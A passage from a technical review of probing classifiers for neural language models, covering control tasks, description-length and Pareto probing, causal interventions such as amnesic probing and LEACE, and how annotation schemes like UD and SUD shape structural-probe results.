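The experiments are weaker still. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity (in accuracy) and by information gain (in cross-entropy), for English, French and Spanish. The rank correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They call this high agreement because the correlations are similar to those they got when comparing accuracy with cross-entropy under a single type of control, which were between 0.06 and 0.18. A fairer reading is that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy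 changes the ranking so much that the experiment can't show whether the controls agree. The theory is about comparing the two criteria when both are measured in cross-entropy, and none of the three comparisons they report does this.

A later proposal changes what the baseline does. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much a representation adds for someone who already has the baseline B:

I_V(h → z | B) = H_V(z | B) − H_V(z | B, h)

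The measure counts only information that probes in V, the family the researcher allows, can use. It compares a probe that sees the baseline and a vector of zeros with one that sees the baseline and the representation. Simply subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's can miss what the representation adds when the two carry different information. Suppose static vectors, used as the baseline, determine the tag for half of the words and the representation determines it for the other half. Subtraction gives zero, even though the representation adds a great deal. Because the measure is defined for a particular family of probes, it also avoids the conclusion that every representation contains everything.

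### Counting the effort

A measure of how easily a probe can extract a property should include the effort required. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) does this by treating probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, sending that label takes 1 bit, and at 0.99 it takes about 0.01. Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to communicate it.

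In the variational version, Alice pays for the probe's weights directly:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p_θ(z_i | h_i)]

α is a distribution over the weights θ that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term is the price of the weights, and the rest is the average price of the labels. A probe that needs many precise weights is expensive.

The online version charges for training data instead:

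L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θi (block i+1 of the labels | its representations)

Alice sends the first t₁ labels (0.1% of the data in these experiments) uncompressed, using log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then each train a probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses hers to compress the next block. They repeat this with roughly twice as much data each time until Bob has all the labels. If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, most blocks take few bits to send.

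Voita and Titov tested the code-length measure on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random ones, so selectivity was negative. The variational code was still shorter for the real labels, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. On the first contextual layer, the lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. Across ten settings of the probe's size and depth on the context-free vectors, accuracy was higher on the random task in eight, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. Changing the random seed also changed which contextual layer had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

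The measure also helps distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. On parts of speech in a larger dataset, a probe scored 97.8% on a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the online code was 53% longer for the random version. Voita and Titov point out that researchers had previously brought out such differences by using smaller probes or less training data, which are indirect ways of accounting for the effort a probe needs.

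*Pareto Probing* objects that description length still isn't neutral, because the variational version depends on the prior, α, and a researcher could choose one that favours the probes they prefer. It proposes reporting accuracy and complexity separately. Three of its four authors had also co-written the paper that recommended the most powerful probe, but here they argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity makes sense alone. Maximizing accuracy amounts to ordinary part-of-speech tagging, while maximizing simplicity favours one-hot vectors, which encode only the word's identity, over BERT.

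For linear probes, they controlled complexity by adding a penalty to the loss:

−Σ log p(z_i | h_i) + λ‖W‖*

Here ‖W‖* is the nuclear norm, a measure of the size of the probe's weight matrix W, and a larger λ forces a simpler probe. For multilayer probes, they measured complexity by how accurately a probe could memorize shuffled training labels. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Plotting all such probes for one representation gives a curve, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes the curve in one number.

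FastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT on part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. It is implausible that one-hot vectors, which encode only word identity, contain more grammatical information than BERT, so Pimentel and colleagues blame the task. When they made the probes build whole dependency trees, BERT led in English with a hypervolume of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, and fastText stayed slightly ahead only in Marathi, with 0.27 to 0.25. Probably the most useful practical lesson of the dispute is that much of the trouble with probes came from testing them on a task that looking up each word can mostly solve.

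### From a complaint to a checklist

When Belinkov and Glass complained that probing lacked foundations (their sentence says these are "in place", presumably a slip for "needed"), only a few studies had compared different probes. Those studies had found that deeper probes scored higher but didn't change which model or layer came out best, so the choice of probe seemed unimportant. The papers on control tasks, description length, information gain and Pareto curves all appeared between September 2019 and October 2020. Belinkov's review, published in its final form in 2022, drew advice from them.

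| If a study ... | Belinkov's advice |
|---|---|
| uses a probe at all | Define the task, dataset and model on both sides, and give lower and upper bounds |
| probes a property of words | Add a control task |
| probes a property of sentences | Add a control dataset, which holds the property constant when training the original model |
| asks how easy a property is to extract | Measure the probe's complexity |
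| introduces a new kind of probe | Report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity |
| asks whether the model uses the property | Intervene on the representations |

He also suggests using probes without trainable parameters where possible, but doesn't expect every study to do everything he suggests. He thinks absolute claims about the quality of a representation remain hard to justify, and that the new controls mainly support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another.

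Belinkov matches measures to purposes, which is closer to a checklist than to the theoretical foundation that was missing in 2019. Selectivity, information gain and description length rest on different ideas of what it means for a representation to encode a property, and they can rank the same representations differently. Belinkov does not resolve that disagreement.

At least one item on the checklist, the control task, is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, presents control tasks and selectivity as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful. It goes too far in concluding from high selectivity that a representation genuinely encodes the property, because control accuracy depends so much on the representation. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang's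 procedure closely, assigning a random part of speech to every word in its dataset. These examples can't show how many probing studies of large language models follow the checklist, since researchers who skip the controls have little reason to mention them.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from the step-by-step reasoning of two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict whether patching a state (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting where in the reasoning a state came from.

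The study uses two controls. One gives all states at the same position a single random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave every occurrence of a word the same tag. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe can tell successes from failures without relying on position. The study measures selectivity in AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random success above a random failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

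## Whether a model uses what a probe can decode

A probe can beat its baselines and show high selectivity even when it decodes information that the original model never uses. This can happen because researchers train the probe g after the original model f is finished, so g plays no part in producing f's output ŷ. The probe's score depends on what is in the vectors at layer l, regardless of what the later layers do with them.

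Suppose a model's output depends only on the score w·h, where h = (h₁, h₂) is the last hidden vector and w = (0, 1). If h₁ is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, a probe that reads h₁ will always identify grammatical number correctly. But changing h₁ from 1 to −1 doesn't change w·h, so the number information in h₁ has no effect on the output. If w were (1, 1), the probe would be just as accurate, but changing h₁ would change the score.

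Belinkov and Glass wrote that one limitation of probing was that most studies measured how strongly parts of a network correlated with linguistic properties, while the field lacked a measure of causation. Rogers and colleagues quoted Tenney and colleagues, who wrote that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used", and suggested looking instead for what BERT relies on when it makes a prediction. In his later review, Belinkov wrote that early probing work had largely assumed that models use the information a probe can decode.

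### Probing scores and task performance

In 2017 Vanmassenhove, Du and Way studied how translation systems handle the English simple past and present perfect. Belinkov and Glass report that a classifier could predict tense from the encoder's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the correct tense. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that the systems lost some of the information during decoding. But the two figures come from different tasks, and a system that gets the tense right in 79% of its translations is presumably using some of that information.

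*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a similar gap in a recurrent network that had learned to fill in missing word endings in Basque. Even when the network predicted the wrong ending, probes could largely recover the information it needed to predict the right one.

Cífka and Bojar (2018), in *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?*, compared whole systems. Translation networks with attention normally have no single vector for a sentence, because the decoder uses the vector of every word. They designed variants that compress the English sentence into a fixed-size representation, and trained them to translate into German or Czech. They measured translation quality with BLEU, an automatic score for overlap with a human translation. They tested the representations on ten classification tasks and seven similarity tasks, and on whether paraphrases ended up close together.

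For the Czech systems, most measures of the representation correlated negatively with BLEU, at −0.57 on average. The pattern was weaker for German. Of the nine Czech systems with a fixed-size representation, the one with the highest BLEU (18.4) had the lowest average on the classification tasks (70.0%), while the one with the lowest BLEU (5.4) averaged 73.0%.

Much of this may come from the number of attention heads in the encoder. Systems with more heads translated better but scored worse on the classification and similarity tasks. The heads tended to divide a sentence into stretches of roughly equal length, so when a paraphrase swaps the subject and object, the same content ends up in a different part of the representation. The better translation systems may therefore have had the information in a form that simple classifiers have trouble extracting. The study is good evidence that probing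 scores can be a poor guide to how well a model performs its task, but it doesn't test whether a given system uses a given property.

### Properties the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used a more direct test. They trained models on data in which a property could not help with the task, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this control dataset, so a model gains nothing by distinguishing past from present. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects, and trained comparison models on equally large random samples of the full data.

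The probes did about equally well whether or not the property had varied in training. For a recurrent encoder that averages its states, accuracy was 82.9% with variation and 82.8% without it for tense, 79.5% and 78.8% for subject number, and 76.1% and 75.5% for object number. Guessing would give 50%. The probes could not have reached this accuracy by memorizing words, because the verbs and nouns that carried the property in their test data did not appear in their training data.

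Much of the information came from the models' word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When the encoder started from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random embeddings, accuracy was similar whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

In a synthetic version of the task, the model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect which strings contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. It was less accurate on smaller encoders, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains information the task doesn't require.

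The parser-based rules that sorted sentences by tense for the control datasets agreed with an existing probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so the datasets probably included some present-tense pairs. There seem to be too few of these to explain the nearly identical accuracies. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one.

### Correcting a hidden state

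To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can change the property inside the model and watch the output. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did this with a two-layer LSTM language model and subject-verb agreement. They first trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the model later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, well before the verb. So they intervened there:

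1. Run the model up to the subject and stop.
2. Apply the probe to the hidden state h and compute its error L against the correct number z.
3. Compute how the error changes with each value in h, and move h slightly in the direction that reduces it.
4. Let the model process the rest of the sentence from the altered state.

The third step is

h′ = h − η ∇_h L(g(h), z)

where the step size η was 0.5. They changed the memory cells, the LSTM's longer-term store, in the same way. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unaltered model scored the incorrect "suggest" slightly above "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75, where higher is better). After the correction, "suggest" fell to −6.44 and "suggests" rose to −5.69.

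Accuracy on the agreement test rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense sentences with the same grammar. Giulianelli and colleagues call the effect large, but the test had only 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the gains were about 3 and 18 sentences. They conclude that their probes had found features the model uses. The intervention supports this, since altering what the probe reads changed the model's choice of verb several words later.

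Belinkov and Glass objected that the study didn't report the effect on overall model quality, for example by measuring perplexity (how badly a model predicts a text). Giulianelli and colleagues do say they found no strong differences in such a check on a small corpus, but they give figures for only one example sentence.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the model's representations. If BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words, its predictions should get worse without it. The researchers removed properties with Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which uses probes to find what to delete.

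A linear probe with weights w reads a property from the score w·h. To delete what it reads, subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), w·h is 4 and w·w is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (1, −1). Then w·h′ = 0, so this probe can no longer decode the property. For a property with several classes, the probe has a matrix W with one row per class, and a projection matrix P removes the directions of all the rows at once, so that WPh = 0. Another probe may still find the property along other directions. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until a new probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most frequent label.

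Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT base and passed the altered vectors to its word-prediction step. Because any deletion might make the predictions worse, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In the results below, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
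|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT relied on part-of-speech information, especially for function words. When the word was hidden, deleting information about coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 66 points on determiners such as "the" but by only 9 points on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

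Deleting information about phrase boundaries, by contrast, did not harm the model's performance, although a probe could find them with about 84% accuracy (always guessing the more common label gives about 59%). Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion, but six points are too few to rule out a correlation.

The phrase-boundary result concerns only the model's last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting phrase starts and ends from that layer lowered BERT's score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. Deletion did the most harm in the middle layers, so BERT may well have used phrase boundaries earlier and only still carried them at the end.

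### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Belinkov contrasts these two studies. Giulianelli and colleagues found that probes can identify features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues found that they do not always do so. Both can be true, and Elazar and colleagues' own results for parts of speech support Giulianelli and colleagues' finding.

The rest of the difference comes from what the two studies tested. Giulianelli and colleagues chose the number of the subject, which determines the correct verb form on their test. They also intervened early, which left several words for the change to take effect. Elazar and colleagues measured how six properties affected the prediction of every kind of word, and their main results come from the last layer. The correction to the LSTM would also have looked unimportant by that broader standard, because it barely affected general word prediction.

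Feder and colleagues (2021) use adversarial training to remove a property from a language model. They train a probe to predict the property while updating the model to make the probe fail. To preserve a related property, they train a second probe and update the model to help it succeed. Belinkov reports that this method gave accurate estimates of a property's effect on later tasks. But it changes the model's weights, so it is less suited to explaining the original model. Elazar and colleagues avoided adversarial training for this reason.

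Lovering and colleagues (2021) provide the main evidence in favour of probing. They used description length to measure how easily a probe could extract a property, and found that easier properties were more likely to guide the model's predictions. This is still a correlation, but it suggests that ease of extraction is a better sign that a model uses a property than probe accuracy, which failed as a sign of use in Elazar and colleagues' comparison.

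### Deleting the wrong features

Amnesic probing assumes that the probe reads only the property in question. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can fail even in very favourable conditions. They assumed a representation with two separate parts, z_m for the model's main task and z_p for the concept to delete, where z_p alone is enough to predict the concept perfectly. A probe of the usual kind looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. If z_m also happens to separate the examples closest to that boundary, giving it some weight widens the margin. The probe then reads a mixture:

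g(z) = w_p·z_p + w_m·z_m, with w_m ≠ 0

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a classifier that predicts a person's profession and ignores gender. Suppose the first number in a vector records profession and the second records gender, and the classifier checks only whether the first is positive. Two people with the same profession but different genders have the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3). If the gender probe has the slanted weights (1, 2), projection turns these into (−0.4, 0.2) and (2, −1). The classifier now gives the two people different professions, so the projection, which was meant to remove gender, has made the classifier depend on it.

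They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, as Ravichander and colleagues had done, so the concept was of no use to the classifiers. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept to delete was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". INLP should not have affected this classifier's accuracy. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for deletion, repeated projection eventually reduced its accuracy to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would interpret such a drop as a sign that the model had been using negation.

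Elazar and colleagues' random control offers little protection here, because random directions are unlikely to hit the main-task features that a slanted probe removes. Their other control gives the model the correct labels of the deleted property and retrains the final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss probably came from deleting the property. But if the property agrees with the main task in 90% of cases, its labels alone would restore accuracy to 90%, even if the deletion had destroyed the features the model used. Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial removal also fails, and in one test it made a classifier start using a property it had not used before. They did not test Feder and colleagues' version, which adds a protective probe.

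### Newer projections and swaps

INLP also deletes a great deal. For dependency labels, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection, which doesn't train a probe, deletes one direction per class: the difference between the average vector for that class and the average for all the other classes. LEACE, a method from 2023, provably removes everything a linear probe could use. Each method deleted 41 directions for dependency labels, 45 for fine parts of speech and 12 for coarse ones.

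| Word prediction after deleting ... | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

(Each "Random" column uses as many random directions as the method to its left.)

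In the INLP rerun, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, this means there is no evidence that BERT uses those two. The rerun needed 779 projections for dependency labels, more than the vector has dimensions, so almost nothing was left of the vector in either condition. With the newer methods, random deletion has almost no effect on accuracy, while targeted deletion clearly lowers it. BERT seems to use all three properties, but the original study greatly overestimated how much accuracy it loses without them. Removing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points, not 87.

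Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the data for named entities and phrase boundaries. They think those experiments would have added little, but without them the study lacks the one clear case of a property that was decodable and apparently unused. The newer methods also don't fully resolve the problem Kumar and colleagues raised. If a main-task feature is correlated with the concept, the class averages differ on that feature too, so mean projection removes part of it. LEACE has the same problem because it must remove every linear trace of the concept.

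Deletion may be the wrong operation in any case. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared it with swapping, where the researcher changes singular to plural instead of erasing number. They gave BERT sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", altered the number of the subject inside the model, and used separately trained probes to check the result. Completeness is how close the subject's number came to the intended value. The other measure is how well the number of the nearest noun ("keys") survived. Canby and colleagues call it selectivity, though it has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure. They combine the two into reliability:

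R = 2CS / (C + S)

C is completeness and S is the survival of the other property, so a method needs both for a high score. These are the results for four of the six methods in BERT's last layer:

| Method | Operation | Completeness | Other property preserved | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear swap by gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
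| INLP | Linear deletion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear deletion | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but pushes the vector to the other side of each probe's boundary instead of onto it. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion does badly because it produces states that match no possible sentence, since an English noun must be either singular or plural, like "boy" or "boys". Gradient methods, which are closely related to Giulianelli and colleagues' correction, were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

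The comparison itself uses probes to score the results, and these were trained only on unaltered vectors. A deletion counts as complete only if the probe assigns equal probability to singular and plural, which it may not do for a kind of vector it wasn't trained on. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the low scores for deletion.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to newer language models, including Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million). It introduces a swapping method called HDMI, which reached perfect completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep and two gradient methods on most of the grammatical tests. The paper does not compare HDMI with any deletion method.

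## Linguistic formalisms as the targets of probing

A probe learns from labelled examples, and the labels come from a theory of grammar or meaning. When researchers report that BERT encodes dependency trees, they mean trees as defined by one annotation scheme. Each such scheme, or linguistic formalism, has its own labels and rules for applying them, so the correct analysis of a sentence can differ between formalisms.

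A dependency tree links every word to one other word, its head, except for the root, which has none. Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme for many languages, links content words directly and attaches function words, such as prepositions and forms of "be", beneath them. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) makes those function words the heads. The two schemes analyse "The letters from the lawyer were kind" as follows:

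| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The | letters | letters |
| letters | kind | were |
| from | lawyer | letters |
| the | lawyer | lawyer |
| lawyer | letters | from |
| were | kind | none (root) |
| kind | none (root) | were |

A probe that reproduced UD perfectly would get only two of the seven words right by the SUD standard. Both analyses are valid. UD makes trees more alike across languages, even though another language may express "from" with a word ending, while SUD shows such differences.

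Theories of meaning also differ, for example in how they label semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. In "The lawyer bought a book", PropBank labels the lawyer Arg0, a numbered role whose exact meaning depends on the verb. VerbNet uses Agent, one of about 30 roles that verbs share. FrameNet uses Buyer, which is specific to buying. If the lawyer sells the book instead, the PropBank and VerbNet labels stay the same, but the FrameNet label changes to Seller.

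### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's vectors contain whole dependency trees. They used the distance between two words in a tree, which is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because words at distance 1 are directly linked.

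The probe is a matrix B, which transforms the vectors so that squared distances between them match distances in the tree:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

The formula multiplies the difference between two words' vectors by B and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. In the UD tree above, "kind" is one link from both "letters" and "were", which are two links from each other. Placing "letters" at (0, 0), "kind" at (1, 0) and "were" at (1, 1) gives squared distances that match the link counts exactly, since 1² + 1² = 2. Training adjusts B to minimize the average gap between squared distance and tree distance. For a new sentence, an algorithm joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. A second matrix, trained so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector matches the word's depth in the tree, shows which end of a link is the head.

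Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on newspaper text annotated with Stanford Dependencies, another dependency scheme.

| Representation | Correct links, ignoring direction (%) | Correlation with tree distances |
|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo word vectors in an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
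| BERT large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The trees could be represented in relatively few dimensions. Giving the transformed vectors more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, although the original vectors have 768 or 1,024.

The test assumes that syntax is a single tree, that a linear transformation can expose it as squared distance, and that the treebank (the collection of annotated sentences) has the right tree. Hewitt and Manning note in a footnote that distances avoid some rather arbitrary decisions about heads, so a representation can "disagree" with the annotation on those points. This only partly removes the dependence on a formalism. When direction is ignored, UD and SUD have the same links between "from" and "lawyer" and between "were" and "kind", but two of the six links still differ. "Letters" and "were" are two links apart in UD and one in SUD, so B has to fit one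 distance or the other.

Even with a single formalism, which method does better depends on the measure. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with an equally small parser, a program trained to build the tree directly. The parser found more correct links in seven of nine languages, but the structural probe did better on the correlation between predicted and true distances in the tree.

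### Changing the annotation scheme

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained structural probes on UD and SUD versions of the same treebanks in 13 languages. They used a multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo for each language, and scored the percentage of words with the correct head. On average, BERT's vectors fitted UD better, by 3 points at layer 7 and by 4 points for a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese the gap reached more than 10 points in some layers. Basque leaned towards SUD, and Finnish, Korean and Turkish showed no clear preference. (One sentence of the paper gives Turkish a score of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

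Across the 13 languages, UD's advantage had a correlation of 0.82 with the increase in tree height from UD to SUD. SUD trees are taller because function words add levels. In the letters sentence, the longest path down from the root has three links in the UD tree and four in the SUD tree. Average height rises from 4.40 to 8.18 in the Japanese treebank but only from 3.01 to 3.37 in the Turkish one.

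To check whether SUD is harder to learn, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on both schemes. The parsers found the correct head for 89.9% of words in UD and 89.6% in SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the parsers could adjust BERT's weights, while a structural probe has to reproduce every long distance with one matrix. SUD's taller trees may still be harder for the probe, so at least part of the apparent preference for UD could come from the probe rather than BERT.

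For semantic roles, the choice of scheme changed which layers a probe drew on. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, used English and German texts that carry PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet labels at once, so the sentences were identical and only the labels changed. Their probe received a weighted mixture of multilingual BERT's layers:

ē = γ Σ_l s_l e_l

Here e_l is a word's vector at layer l, γ is a scaling factor, and the weights s_l add up to 1. The probe learns the weights, so a large weight marks a layer it uses heavily. Kuznetsov and Gurevych gave the verb and the participant separate weights.

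| Scheme | English labels | English accuracy | German labels | German accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 0.96 | 10 | 0.71 |
| VerbNet | 23 | 0.94 | 29 | 0.73 |
| FrameNet | 189 | 0.92 | 300 | 0.59 |

For participants, such as "the lawyer", the probes for every scheme used mostly the same layers as a probe for dependency relations. For English verbs, the PropBank probe also used those layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on the layers most useful for identifying the word itself. VerbNet's weights were somewhat higher in the network than FrameNet's. This reliance on word identity fits the design of VerbNet and FrameNet, which both group verbs by meaning before assigning roles. Someone who tested only PropBank would conclude that BERT processes roles alongside syntax, and would miss the part that depends on the verb's meaning.

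The number of labels does not seem to explain the difference in verb weights by itself, although a probe can hardly distinguish 189 roles without information about the verb. German PropBank has only ten labels, yet its verb weights resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trace this to the origin of the German data, which annotators first labeled using FrameNet and which was later converted to PropBank's numbers. The conversion kept each number's meaning consistent within a FrameNet situation, so the probe had detected a difference between two datasets that are both called PropBank.

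### Grammar without meaning

Treebanks contain ordinary sentences, where meaning gives clues to grammar. A probe could predict that "lawyer" is linked to "letters" from the fact that lawyers send letters. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed such clues by replacing words in a UD test set with invented words of the same grammatical form, creating what they called Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. A sentence about letters from a lawyer might become "The glorps from the drave were bick", with the same syntax tree.

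They trained two probes, the structural probe and a small parser, on normal sentences and tested them on normal and nonsense sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The parser's score for correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences, though with BERT it was still 20.4 points above a baseline that used only static word vectors and word positions.

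The structural probe did worse. Its baseline was the most common tree for each sentence length. In distance correlation, BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

The experiment shows that earlier scores mixed grammar with meaning, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes had never seen nonsense sentences in training, so the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes. The models probably also split invented words into unusual pieces, which would disturb the vectors for reasons unrelated to grammar.

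They also object that undirected, unlabelled trees are a very reduced version of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, but just over a billion once directions and UD's 36 relation labels are added. A probe can therefore get many links right just by learning which tree shapes are common.

### Trees without a trained probe

One response is to dispense with the trained probe, and with it the annotated training data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured how much each word affects BERT's prediction of each other word. To find the impact of "letters" on "were", they would blank out "were" and save BERT's vector at that position, then blank out "letters" as well and save the vector again. The impact is the distance between the two vectors:

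f(x_i, x_j) = d(H(x∖{x_i})_i, H(x∖{x_i, x_j})_i)

x is the sentence, the words after the backslash are the blanks, and H(…)_i is BERT's vector at position i. Repeating this for every pair gives a grid of impacts, which a standard parsing algorithm converts into a tree.

On 1,000 English sentences with UD annotation, these trees had the correct head for 41.7% of words, compared with 35.0% for a simple chain and 10.2% for a BERT with random weights. All three methods were given the true root. Ignoring direction, the score was 52.1%, against 39.9% for the chain, so some of the disagreement with UD was over which word is the head. In "It closed on Sunday", the method made "on" the head of "Sunday", as SUD would, whereas UD does the opposite. However, structural probes had fitted UD better than SUD, especially on prepositions.

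Wu and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned its own syntax, and tested whether that syntax was useful. They gave syntax trees extracted from BERT to a classifier of opinions about particular features of a product or restaurant. With these trees, it was 75.99% accurate on laptop reviews and 81.21% on restaurant reviews, compared with 76.08% and 80.98% with trees from a conventional parser. A version that used only word positions reached 75.23% and 81.12%. Neither kind of tree raised accuracy by as much as a point over that version, so the result is weak evidence that BERT's own trees are good.

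Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, repeated the procedure and examined the disagreements with UD, which affected 58% of 21,047 words. A minority, mainly involving prepositions and possessives, matched a plausible alternative analysis. In 35% of the disagreements, the method attached a word to the root of the sentence. For example, in "projects include extending the district", it made "district" depend on "include", although "district" is the object of "extending". No mainstream theory of grammar does this, so switching to SUD would not resolve these disagreements.

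Buder-Gröndahl questions whether human grammar is the right analogy for BERT. A less drastic reading is that the method measures something other than grammar. Buder-Gröndahl suggests that the main verb helps BERT guess many words in a sentence, and a word can help BERT guess another without being its head. The procedure also depends on theory, because the parsing algorithm always returns a tree with one head per word, whether or not BERT has anything like a tree.

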